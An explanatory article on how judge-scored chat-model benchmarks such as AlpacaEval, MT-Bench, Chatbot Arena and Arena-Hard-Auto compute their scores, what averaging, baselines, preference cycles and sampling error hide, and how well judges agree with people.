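# Chat-model benchmarks scored by judges: how AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and similar tests work, and what their overall scores hide

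## How the benchmarks turn answers into one score

A benchmark for a language model is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. When each task has one right answer, a program compares the model's answers with a key and counts the matches. But most requests that people type into a chat model, such as writing a travel blog post or explaining inflation to a child, have many good answers, and a program cannot tell them from bad ones by matching text.

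AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto are benchmarks for open-ended requests like these. Each uses an LLM judge, a language model instructed to compare or grade other models' answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website, uses votes from human visitors instead. All four combine many verdicts into one overall score, which a leaderboard uses to rank the models. Developers quote these scores to show that a new model or training method improves on an old one. How well a score reflects a model's strengths and weaknesses depends first on how it is calculated.

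### Why multiple-choice tests fell short

Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a base model to continue text from a very large collection of documents. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of conversations or on people's preferences between answers. By 2023 users clearly preferred the fine-tuned models, but the difference barely showed on the usual tests, such as MMLU, a prominent multiple-choice test of knowledge across many academic subjects.

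In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues measured the mismatch. They took LLaMA, a family of base models, and Vicuna, a family of chat models they had fine-tuned from LLaMA. They ran both on MMLU and on their new test, MT-Bench, where the language model GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. In the model names, "7B" and "13B" mean 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

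| Model | Fine-tuning data | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-7B (selected) | 4.8 million tokens | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B (all) | 370 million tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 86.4 | 8.99 |

LLaMA-13B scored almost ten points higher on MMLU than the model from the smaller of the two Vicuna training runs, but less than half as high on MT-Bench. Using MMLU scores to choose between them as chat assistants would have led to the wrong choice.

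Part of the table is less favorable to MT-Bench. The two Vicuna-7B models differ only in how much conversation data they were trained on. One was trained on about 3,000 conversations, and the other on about 77 times as many tokens (word pieces). The model trained on more data scored 9.8 points higher on MMLU but only 0.05 higher on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers without improving its MMLU result much. They introduced MT-Bench as a complement to right-answer tests and recommended running both.

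Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which is a poor measure of quality when two good answers may have hardly a phrase in common. People can judge such answers, but the benchmarks use a language model because it is faster and cheaper. AlpacaEval's documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python software, reports that 1,000 comparisons took crowd workers about ten hours and cost $300, while its GPT-4 judge took 24 minutes and cost $13.60.

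### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford University. It uses pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. One answer always comes from a fixed baseline model, and the other comes from the model being tested.

The test set holds 805 instructions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe them as representative of what users typed into Alpaca's public demo. A run goes as follows. The tested model writes one answer to each instruction. The software pairs that answer with the baseline's stored answer to the same instruction and places the two in random order in the judge's prompt. The shuffling guards against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it stands. The judge then gives its preference,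 which the software records as a number between 0 (the baseline's answer is better) and 1 (the tested model's answer is better). If the two answers are identical, the software enters one half. The average of these 805 numbers, in percent, is the win rate:

win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805

Here pᵢ is the judge's preference for the tested model's answer on instruction i. Dubois and colleagues write the same quantity as an expectation, winrate(m, b) = 100 · E[f], where m is the tested model, b the baseline, and f the judge's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer m's answer. They point out that the value lies between 0 and 100, that swapping the two models turns a win rate of w into 100 − w, and that a baseline compared with itself scores 50. The score is therefore relative to the baseline. A score of 50 percent means that the judge has no overall preference between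 the two models' answers, not that the tested model answered half the instructions correctly.

Version 1 of the test, from 2023, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge, and each verdict was all or nothing. Version 2, from January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo, a newer and stronger model, as both baseline and judge, so the judge now compares every model's answers with its own. Version 2 also gives partial credit. The judge names the better answer with a single token, and the software reads the probability the judge gave to each of the two possible tokens. An answer that the judge barely prefers now adds a little over one half to the sum instead of a full point.

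With these changes, GPT-4's win rate fell from 95.3 percent in version 1 to 23.6 percent in version 2, and Alpaca-7B's fell from 26.5 percent to 2.6 percent. Neither model had become worse, so an AlpacaEval score means little without a version number. Since March 2024 the leaderboard has also shown by default a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

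In either version, a small gap between two scores may not reflect a real difference between the models. On the version 1 leaderboard, the open models Guanaco-65B and Vicuna-13B scored 71.8 and 70.4, each with a standard error of 1.6 points. AlpacaEval's developers recommend it for quick comparisons during model development but advise against using it to decide on a release. Their reasons, given in the PyPI documentation, include that the instructions are simple and that the benchmark does not measure harm.

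Suppose the test had five prompts, and the judge gave these probabilities that the tested model's answer was better.

| Prompt | Judge's preference (version 2) | All-or-nothing verdict (version 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an email politely | 0.90 | 1 |
| Suggest a weekend in Lisbon | 0.85 | 1 |
| Explain compound interest | 0.55 | 1 |
| Solve a word problem | 0.20 | 0 |
| Find the bug in a short program | 0.10 | 0 |
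| **Sum** | **2.60** | **3** |

The version 2 win rate is 100 × 2.60 / 5 = 52 percent. With all-or-nothing verdicts, the same preferences would give 100 × 3 / 5 = 60 percent, because the near-tie on compound interest would count as a full win. A leaderboard would show only the 52 percent, so the model would look about level with the baseline.

### MT-Bench

MT-Bench is smaller, with 80 questions written by hand. After running Chatbot Arena for two months, LMSYS, the academic group behind both, sorted visitors' prompts into eight categories: writing, roleplay, information extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science and engineering knowledge, and humanities and social science knowledge. Its members then wrote ten questions for each category. Every question has two turns, and the second builds on the model's first answer. In one writing question, the model must write a blog post about a trip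 to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Each model gives 160 answers in total.

Zheng and colleagues described three modes of judging, which a tester can also combine.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two models' answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. To deal with position bias, the researchers ran each comparison twice with the order reversed and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. The drawback is the number of comparisons. The 28 models LMSYS evaluated in June 2023 form 378 pairs, so judging every pair on all 160 answers would take 60,480 comparisons, or twice that with reversed order.

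In single-answer grading, the judge grades one model's answer at a time, from 1 to 10. Judging the same 28 models this way takes only 4,480 grades. But a judge that never sees two answers together may miss small differences between them. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute grades to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the judge's prompt. The researchers introduced it because GPT-4 misgraded math problems that it could solve when asked separately, as the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. They had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing any answers, then added its solution to the grading prompt. In a trial with 20 cases, the number of faulty judgments fell from 14 to 3. The method works only when the reference is correct, and it helps little with open-ended tasks such as writing a blog post about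 Hawaii.

The published MT-Bench score comes from single-answer grading. GPT-4 grades both turns of every question, with the whole conversation in view when it grades the second, and the score is the plain average of the 160 grades. In miniature, with five questions and ten grades:

| Question | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 9 | 8 |
| Roleplay | 8 | 7 |
| Humanities | 9 | 9 |
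| Mathematics | 4 | 2 |
| Coding | 7 | 5 |
| **Average** | **7.4** | **6.2** |

The ten grades add up to 68, so the score is 6.8. In a real case, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) gives Vicuna-13B an average of 6.81 on first turns and 5.96 on second turns, and the mean of the two is its leaderboard score of 6.39.

Unlike a win rate, an MT-Bench score has no baseline. It depends on what the judge treats as a 6 or a 9, with only the grading prompt as a guide. Each category contributes one eighth of the total, so mathematics counts as much as roleplay. These equal weights come from the decision to write ten questions per category, in which users had no say.

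### Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, and two models answer it side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may continue the conversation before choosing one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot sway it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

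LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities, opened the site in spring 2023. By January 2024 it had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and 77 percent of the conversations were in English. The site later became a separate project named LMArena, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of more than three million votes.

A win rate would be misleading here, since the models do not all face the same opponents. A model that happened to meet weak rivals would look strong. Chiang and colleagues therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor one rating. If model A has the rating a and model B the rating b, the method predicts

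P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal ratings give a probability of one half, and the further a rises above b, the closer the probability comes to 1. The software finds the ratings that make the visitors' actual votes most probable. The site shows evenly matched pairs more often than lopsided ones because votes on them are more informative. To correct for this, the software weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance that its pair would appear.

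The leaderboard prints ratings on a larger scale, which it takes over from the Elo system in chess. On that scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and the formula becomes 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)). On the June 2023 leaderboard from LMSYS, GPT-4 had 1227 points and GPT-3.5-turbo 1130. The gap of 97 points gives 10^(−97/400) ≈ 0.57, and 1 / 1.57 ≈ 0.64. GPT-4 should therefore win about 64 of every 100 votes between the two that produce a winner. That is a clear lead, but it still leaves the weaker model with more than a third of the wins. Against LLaMA-13B, 401 points below, GPT-4 should win 91 times in 100. (The ratings of that month came from Elo's own procedure, which updates the numbers after each vote. Chiang and colleagues later replaced it with the Bradley-Terry fit, which they considered better for statistical estimation. The conversion from gap to probability is the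 same.)

Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them. The operators must therefore fix the scale at some point. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* holds one older model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1114 points and places all others relative to it. A model's rank also takes into account the uncertainty of its rating. It is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

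### Arena-Hard-Auto

Arena-Hard-Auto is meant to approximate Chatbot Arena's ranking without waiting for votes. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from the Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. They sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The researchers removed prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged below five. They then picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500.

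As in AlpacaEval, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, by default a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo in the original setup, first writes its own solution to the prompt. It then rates its preference on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. A heavy defeat lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The judge does this twice per prompt with the order reversed, so each model receives 1,000 verdicts. A Bradley-Terry fit turns these into a win rate against the baseline. Because every comparison involves the same opponent, a model with a larger weighted share of wins always gets the higher rating, unlike in Chatbot Arena.

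Arena-Hard-Auto uses hard prompts to distinguish between similar models. Li and colleagues compared the scores of 20 leading models in pairs and counted the pairs whose confidence intervals did not overlap. These made up 87.4 percent of pairs on Arena-Hard-Auto but only 22.6 percent on MT-Bench. Many of the differences between strong models on an MT-Bench leaderboard may therefore be noise.

The gain came from narrowing the set to what the researchers describe as mostly well-defined, technical problem-solving queries. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high on the seven qualities, while advice on flirting by text message scored low. Someone who wants a model for casual conversation learns little from such a set, even if its confidence intervals are tight. The second version of the benchmark partly corrects this. It has 500 new hard prompts, 250 creative writing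 prompts and newer judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's code repository.

### Who uses these tests now

Researchers who develop training methods still report these scores, usually for models small enough to train on a modest budget. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, August 2026) uses MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 to test whether clearer instructions in the training data lead to better chat models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, October 2026), a tutorial for signal processing engineers, introduces newcomers to both tests. In its own experiments, further training raised a 7B model's MT-Bench score from 5.37 to 6.60. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference) studies how to train stronger models with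 the output of weaker ones, and bases its main results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

Some of the models behind these tests have changed, though the tests have kept their names. The *alpaca eval* page in the manual for EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, and Hugging Face's official *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset page list default settings that date from 2023 and 2024. Lee and colleagues used newer judges.

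| Test and source | Judge | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1, PyPI | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 |
| AlpacaEval 2, PyPI | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| AlpacaEval, EvalScope | GPT-4-1106-preview (a GPT-4 Turbo version) | GPT-4 Turbo |
| AlpacaEval 2, Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4-1106-preview |
| MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4 | none for single grades |
| MT-Bench, Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o (November 2024) | GPT-3.5-turbo for pairwise comparison |
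| Arena-Hard-Auto 0.1, Hugging Face | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 |

There is no single current judge. The AlpacaEval baseline has been more stable and is now three years old. Small models still have much room to improve against it. The 8B models that Lee and colleagues trained offline in their main experiment had raw win rates between 4 and 10 percent. The change of judge is a bigger problem for comparing scores. GPT-4o-mini may not prefer the same answers as GPT-4 Turbo, and in Lee and colleagues' version it returns a win, a loss or a tie, while the standard version 2 judge returns a probability. Their figures can be used to compare their own models with each other, but not with models on the public leaderboard.

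Even with the same judge and questions, the result can depend on whether the judge compares two answers or grades each one. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the better instructions raised a Mistral-7B model's MT-Bench win rate against GPT-3.5-turbo from 35.6 to 43.4 percent, while its average grade slipped from 5.03 to 4.96. The drop in the grade is small enough to be chance, but a reader who saw only the grades would miss the higher win rate and conclude that the new data had done nothing for this model.

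*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports four win rates for each model, along with their average. On AlpacaEval 2, a Qwen2.5-3B model after standard preference training has a raw win rate of 34.9 and a length-controlled win rate of 29.4. On Arena-Hard, its raw win rate is 44.3 and its style-adjusted win rate is 42.4. The average of the four is 37.8.

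## What is lost when verdicts are averaged: the mathematics

An overall score loses information at two points. In each comparison, the judge reduces accuracy, relevance, tone, safety and everything else about an answer to one preference. The benchmark then averages the preferences from all kinds of task into one number. Nobody can work backwards from that number to a model's strengths and weaknesses, because many different combinations of them would give the same number.

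### Many traits in one verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced MT-Bench, acknowledges that information is lost within each verdict. An answer can be helpful in several ways, such as being correct, on topic or original, but the study combines these into one measure. The paper also says that the study largely neglects safety, and suggests that a fuller evaluation should measure each quality separately.

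Suppose a judge grades two models' answers to a question about income tax. One is correct but hard to follow, while the other reads well but gives last year's allowance. Both might get a 7, and from that grade alone the developers can't tell which model needs better writing and which needs better facts.

Whole-number grades also lose detail. An LLM judge assigns a probability to every possible grade, but the benchmark usually keeps only the grade that the judge prints. A judge that assigns 100 percent to a 4 and one that assigns 25 percent to a 3, 40 percent to a 4 and 35 percent to a 5 may both print a 4, although the second judge's average is 4.1. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined the effects on answers to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard questions. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and a five-point scale, the grades conflicted with the same judge's direct comparison in 23.3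 percent of pairs. That figure includes pairs with equal grades but a clear winner, and pairs with unequal grades but a tie, so the lower-graded answer won outright in a smaller share of pairs. When the researchers used a finer scale and took the probability-weighted average, conflicts fell to 14.9 percent. The result is still a single grade that does not separate accuracy from style.

### Many tasks in one mean

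An overall win rate is a weighted sum of the win rates on each type of task:

W = w₁W₁ + w₂W₂ + … + w_K W_K

Here W_k is the model's win rate on task type k, and w_k is the share of the benchmark's prompts that belong to that type. The shares add up to 1. Whoever assembles the prompts sets these weights, deliberately or not.

In a hypothetical comparison against the same baseline, Model A wins 70 percent of writing prompts and 30 percent of coding prompts, while Model B wins 50 percent of each.

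| Prompts in the benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% writing, 50% coding | 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50 | 50 |
| 30% writing, 70% coding | 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 = 42 | 50 |
| 70% writing, 30% coding | 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 | 50 |

Depending only on the mix of prompts, the models tie, B leads by eight points, or A leads by eight points. On the even mix, a novelist and a programmer would both see a tie, though the models are not equally good for either's work. The second version of Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. Model A's pooled score there would be 43.3 if it did as badly on all the hard prompts as it does on coding.

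The gap between two models' overall scores is the weighted sum of their gaps on each task type. If one model leads on every type, it leads overall under any mix of prompts, but if each model leads on some types, either can lead overall, depending on the mix. In a benchmark with eight categories, a model's overall score gives one equation for eight unknown category scores, so the overall scores do not show which case applies.

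### How often a model wins, but not by how much

With all-or-nothing verdicts, each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions is worth 100/805, or about 0.12 points. Suppose a model has a win rate of 60 percent, and a new version is identical except on eight instructions, where its answers now contain an invented drug dose or advice to delete the wrong files. If the old version won five of those eight comparisons and the new one loses all eight, the win rate falls from 60.0 to 59.4, a drop that slightly clumsy sentences in five answers could also have caused.

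The partial credit in AlpacaEval 2 does not solve this problem, because it measures how confident the judge is that one answer is better, not how much better the answer is. A judge can be 99 percent sure that the answer with one fewer typo is better.

A model can win more than half of its comparisons and still have a lower average grade than the baseline. Suppose model C beats the baseline by one grade point on each of 55 prompts and loses by five points on each of the other 45. Its win rate is 55 percent, but its average grade relative to the baseline is (55 × 1 − 45 × 5)/100 = −1.7 points.

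Grades record the size of a failure, within the limits of the scale. On MT-Bench, a terrible answer that gets a 1 instead of a 9 lowers the average of 160 grades by 8/160, or 0.05 points. Arena-Hard-Auto's preference scale stops at "strongly preferred", so a dangerous answer can count the same as one that is merely much worse.

### Cycles and the choice of baseline

Ranking models by one number assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, but preferences can violate this rule. Suppose that three kinds of task each make up a third of the prompts, and that three models always finish in the following orders on them.

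| Model | Coding | Writing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Suppose a judge compares models A, B and C on equal numbers of coding, writing and advice prompts. A beats B on coding and advice, so it wins 67 percent of their comparisons. B beats C on coding and writing, and C beats A on writing and advice, each also winning 67 percent. The judge is consistent on every prompt, but the totals form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the problem of combining pairwise preferences back at least to Condorcet's work on majority voting in the eighteenth century.

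No single rating per model can describe this result. The favourite in each pair must have the higher rating, so A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. A Bradley-Terry fit would give all three models the same rating and predict even odds for each pair, although the real odds are two to one.

The cycle also makes the ranking depend on the baseline.

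| Baseline | Win rates | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 67, A 50, B 33 | C, A, B |
| B | A 67, B 50, C 33 | A, B, C |
| C | B 67, C 50, A 33 | B, C, A |

Each model comes first under one baseline and last under another. Cycles can also arise on a single prompt. If the table's columns were accuracy, clarity and creativity, and the judge chose whichever answer was better on two of the three, its verdicts would form the same cycle. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles as random error and mentions that its method does not cover cyclic preferences between accurate and creative answers.

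Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers of 20 models in every pairing, twice in each order, and averaged the four results. For three models of similar strength, strict cycles appeared on 2.9 percent of the instructions. The rate rose to 8.5 percent when they also treated near-even verdicts as ties and counted contradictions such as "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C". For three models far apart in strength, this broader rate was 4.0 percent.

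Later studies tested judges on other material. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used long answers to questions, *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used machine-written summaries, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) used reading passages and student essays from schools. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce strict cycles in 25 percent of triples.

| Study and material | Judge | Strict cycles | Including ties |
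|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, three similar models | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, three similar models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 20.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard | Llama-3.1-70B | – | 15.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M*, long answers | GPT-4o | 4.7% | – |
| *LFQA-HP-1M*, long answers | Llama-4 | 12.2% | – |
| *LFQA-HP-1M*, long answers | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | – |
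| Gupta and Kumar, coherence of summaries | four judges | 0.8–4.1% | – |
| Brocai and Becker, school texts | six judges | 0.0% | 3.6–29.3% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, since some studies count instructions and others count sets of answers, but ties account for most of the large figures. Averages can also hide a few bad cases. Gupta and Kumar's rates look low, but on coherence, 33 to 50 percent of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge. One cycle is not alarming, because eight summaries per document give 56 triples that could form one. The worst document is more concerning, since 30.4 percent of its triples were cycles, more than random choices would produce on average.

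Most cycles seem to come from noise between nearly equal answers. In Xu and colleagues' test with three similar models, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave contradictory verdicts on 68 instructions. On 67 of them, at least one verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. Only one contradiction occurred among the 217 instructions where the order made no difference. The researchers take such cases as a sign that a judge's criteria can be truly circular, but a single case is weak evidence. Asking the judge to reason before deciding made its verdicts depend less on order but raised the number of contradictions from 68 to 153.

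The noise largely cancels when verdicts are averaged over all 805 instructions. Xu and colleagues found no strict cycle among the 20 models' overall win rates when they used both orders. When they used one random order per comparison, as AlpacaEval does, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

But rankings can shift even without a full cycle. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the baseline. Only 20 percent of the models kept the same position throughout. Between any two of the rankings, an average of 61 percent kept their position. Some of these shifts would happen anyway, because small errors are enough to swap models that are nearly level. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings brought the ranking slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's. With both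 rankings adjusted for length, the rank correlation rose from 95.0 to 96.4 percent.

Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistent verdicts matter less than one would expect from their number. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood (the measure of fit that the software maximises) by exactly the gap between the two ratings, so the change is close to zero for nearly equal items and large for a lopsided pair. Their data fit the argument. Across 12 combinations of judge and text collection, a judge's consistency on far-apart pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of its final ranking, compared with 0.25 for close pairs. On the reading passages, the small model Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict after a swap in only 22 percent of comparisons, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, yet its ranking was almost as accurate. However, these school texts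 varied widely in quality. Models at the top of a leaderboard are close together, and Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more there.

### Floors and ceilings

Even with perfectly transitive preferences, a baseline that is much stronger or weaker than the tested models compresses their scores. Under Chatbot Arena's rating formula, two models 100 rating points apart have expected win rates of 57.1 and 42.9 percent against a baseline halfway between them, a gap of 14.3 percentage points. Against a baseline rated 600 points above the better model, their expected win rates are 3.1 and 1.7 percent, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. Random error also shrinks near the end of the scale, but not by as much. With 805 all-or-nothing verdicts per model, the first gap is almost six times its standard error, and the second is less than twice its standard error.

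Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested this on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto's second version. They used each of 22 models as the baseline in turn and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all possible pairings. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, made the worst baseline, and weak models did poorly too. On about 500 prompts, o3 beat every rival, so those prompts gave little information about which rivals were better. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 put 21 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order, while the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, got only 5 wrong.

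The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking differed by 0.18 between the best and worst of five judges when they compared all pairs, and by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines, depending on the judge. A good baseline is close in strength to the models under test, so it has to change as they improve. Developers of small models and developers of leading models would therefore need different baselines, and their win rates would no longer be comparable.

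Fixed scales also limit how much improvement a score can show. GPT-4's win rate of 95.3 percent on the first version of AlpacaEval left less than five percentage points for better models to gain. On MT-Bench, which has a maximum score of 10, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 in 2023 and GPT-4 scored 8.99, a difference of 1.05 points. A stronger model can score at most 1.01 points above GPT-4, even if it improves on GPT-4 by more than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5.

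### Sampling error

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of all the prompts it could have contained, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For n all-or-nothing verdicts and a true win rate p, the standard error is

SE = 100 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 805, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval for a score of 50 runs from about 46.5 to 53.5. For a win rate of 71.8 percent, the formula gives 1.6 points, the same standard error that AlpacaEval's first leaderboard listed for Guanaco-65B. Graded preferences between 0 and 1 vary less than all-or-nothing verdicts, so the standard error in version 2 is usually smaller.

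Splitting the score by task type increases the error. If AlpacaEval had eight equal categories of about 100 instructions, each category's win rate would have a standard error of 5 points. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category. A win rate near 50 percent on ten questions would have a standard error of 15.8 points, though MT-Bench's grades are a little more informative than wins and losses. Suppose the grades within a category, averaged over both turns of each question, have a standard deviation of 2.5. The category mean then has a standard error of 2.5/√10 ≈ 0.8, and a mean of 7.0 has a 95 percent interval from about 5.2 to 8.8. A model could score a point higher in mathematics than in coding by chance. Under the same assumption, the overall mean of 80 questions has a standard error of only 0.28, but it does not show how the model's performance differs between categories.

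Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts it takes to tell two models apart by comparing each with a baseline. Only prompts on which the two models get different verdicts count, and these made up between 45 and 61 percent of the total, depending on the baseline. If one model does better on 55 percent of them, a tester needs 617 such prompts, or between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The benchmark's 750 prompts are too few for that, but they are enough to detect a 60 percent share, which takes at most 341 prompts in total.

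Chatbot Arena has far more data, but when the top models are close, which one ranks first can still depend on very few verdicts. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, estimated how much each verdict influences the ratings, removed the most influential verdicts, and refitted the ratings. They recorded how many verdicts they had to remove before a different model ranked first.

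| Test | Who gave the verdicts | Removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | visitors | 2 | 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 | 49,938 |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 40 | 2,400 |
| MT-Bench | human experts | 92 | 3,355 |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much lower-ranked models, Vicuna-13B (43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (45th). Removing those votes moved it ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. This fits the point about lopsided pairs, where a surprising result changes a rating much more than an expected one.

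The finding is less dramatic than it sounds. Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, and removing two of the 57,477 at random would almost never have this effect. The two leading models were also versions of the same model and practically tied, so a reader could have treated them as equals and lost nothing. MT-Bench held up better, which the researchers attribute to its expert voters and carefully written questions. It also had only six models in this dataset, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

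Standard errors and confidence intervals measure only the random variation from sampling prompts within one mix. Using ten times as many prompts, with the same proportions of writing and coding, would shrink the standard error to about a third, but the overall score of model A from the earlier example would still be wrong for a programmer.

### When the average is the right summary

An average is exactly what some users need. Suppose a company's staff send a chat model the same mix of requests as the benchmark, like the same traits in an answer as the judge does, and care equally about every win and loss. The overall win rate is then the best single estimate of how often they would prefer the model to the baseline. A breakdown would add noise without changing the choice, unless the company could use different models for different tasks. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's instructions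 represent the users of Alpaca's demo, and for those users its mix of tasks was sensible.

The benchmark's mix of tasks need not match the user's perfectly. Let d be the share of prompts that would have to move from one task type to another to turn the benchmark's mix into the user's, and let r be the difference between the model's best and worst win rates by task type. The user's win rate differs from the published one by at most d × r. For model A, r is 40 points. Going from an even mix to 70 percent writing moves 20 percent of the prompts, and 0.2 × 40 gives the eight points in the example. For model B, r is zero, so its score of 50 holds for any mix. A reader who knows only the overall score does not know r, so cannot tell how far to trust the score for a different mix.

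A difference in priorities has no such bound. Someone who drafts advertisements may find a dull answer as useless as a false one and can discard either with little harm, so counting wins is a fair measure for that person. A pharmacist who asks about drug interactions may reasonably prefer a model that loses most comparisons on style but never invents a dose.

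## Do judges' verdicts match people's?

A win rate helps people choose a model only if the judge prefers the same answers they do. Researchers test this by showing the same pairs of answers to a judge and to a group of people and counting how often their choices match. In the best-known result, from the study that introduced MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other.

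### The MT-Bench study

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the researchers collected answers to all 80 questions from three proprietary models (Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and the 13B versions of LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. They recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, and paid them $20 for judging 20 questions. The raters cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers call them experts because they expected them to be more skilled than average crowd workers. But each rater got random questions, so some may have judged answers outside their field.

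GPT-4 judged the same pairs, and a verdict that changed when the answers swapped places counted as a tie. The researchers defined agreement between GPT-4 and people as the probability that a randomly chosen rater of a randomly chosen question voted the same way as GPT-4. Agreement among people was the probability that two different raters of a randomly chosen question gave the same vote.

| Who agrees with whom | Turn 1, with ties | Turn 1, without ties | Turn 2, with ties | Turn 2, without ties |
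|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise comparison) and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (single-answer grading) and a person | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
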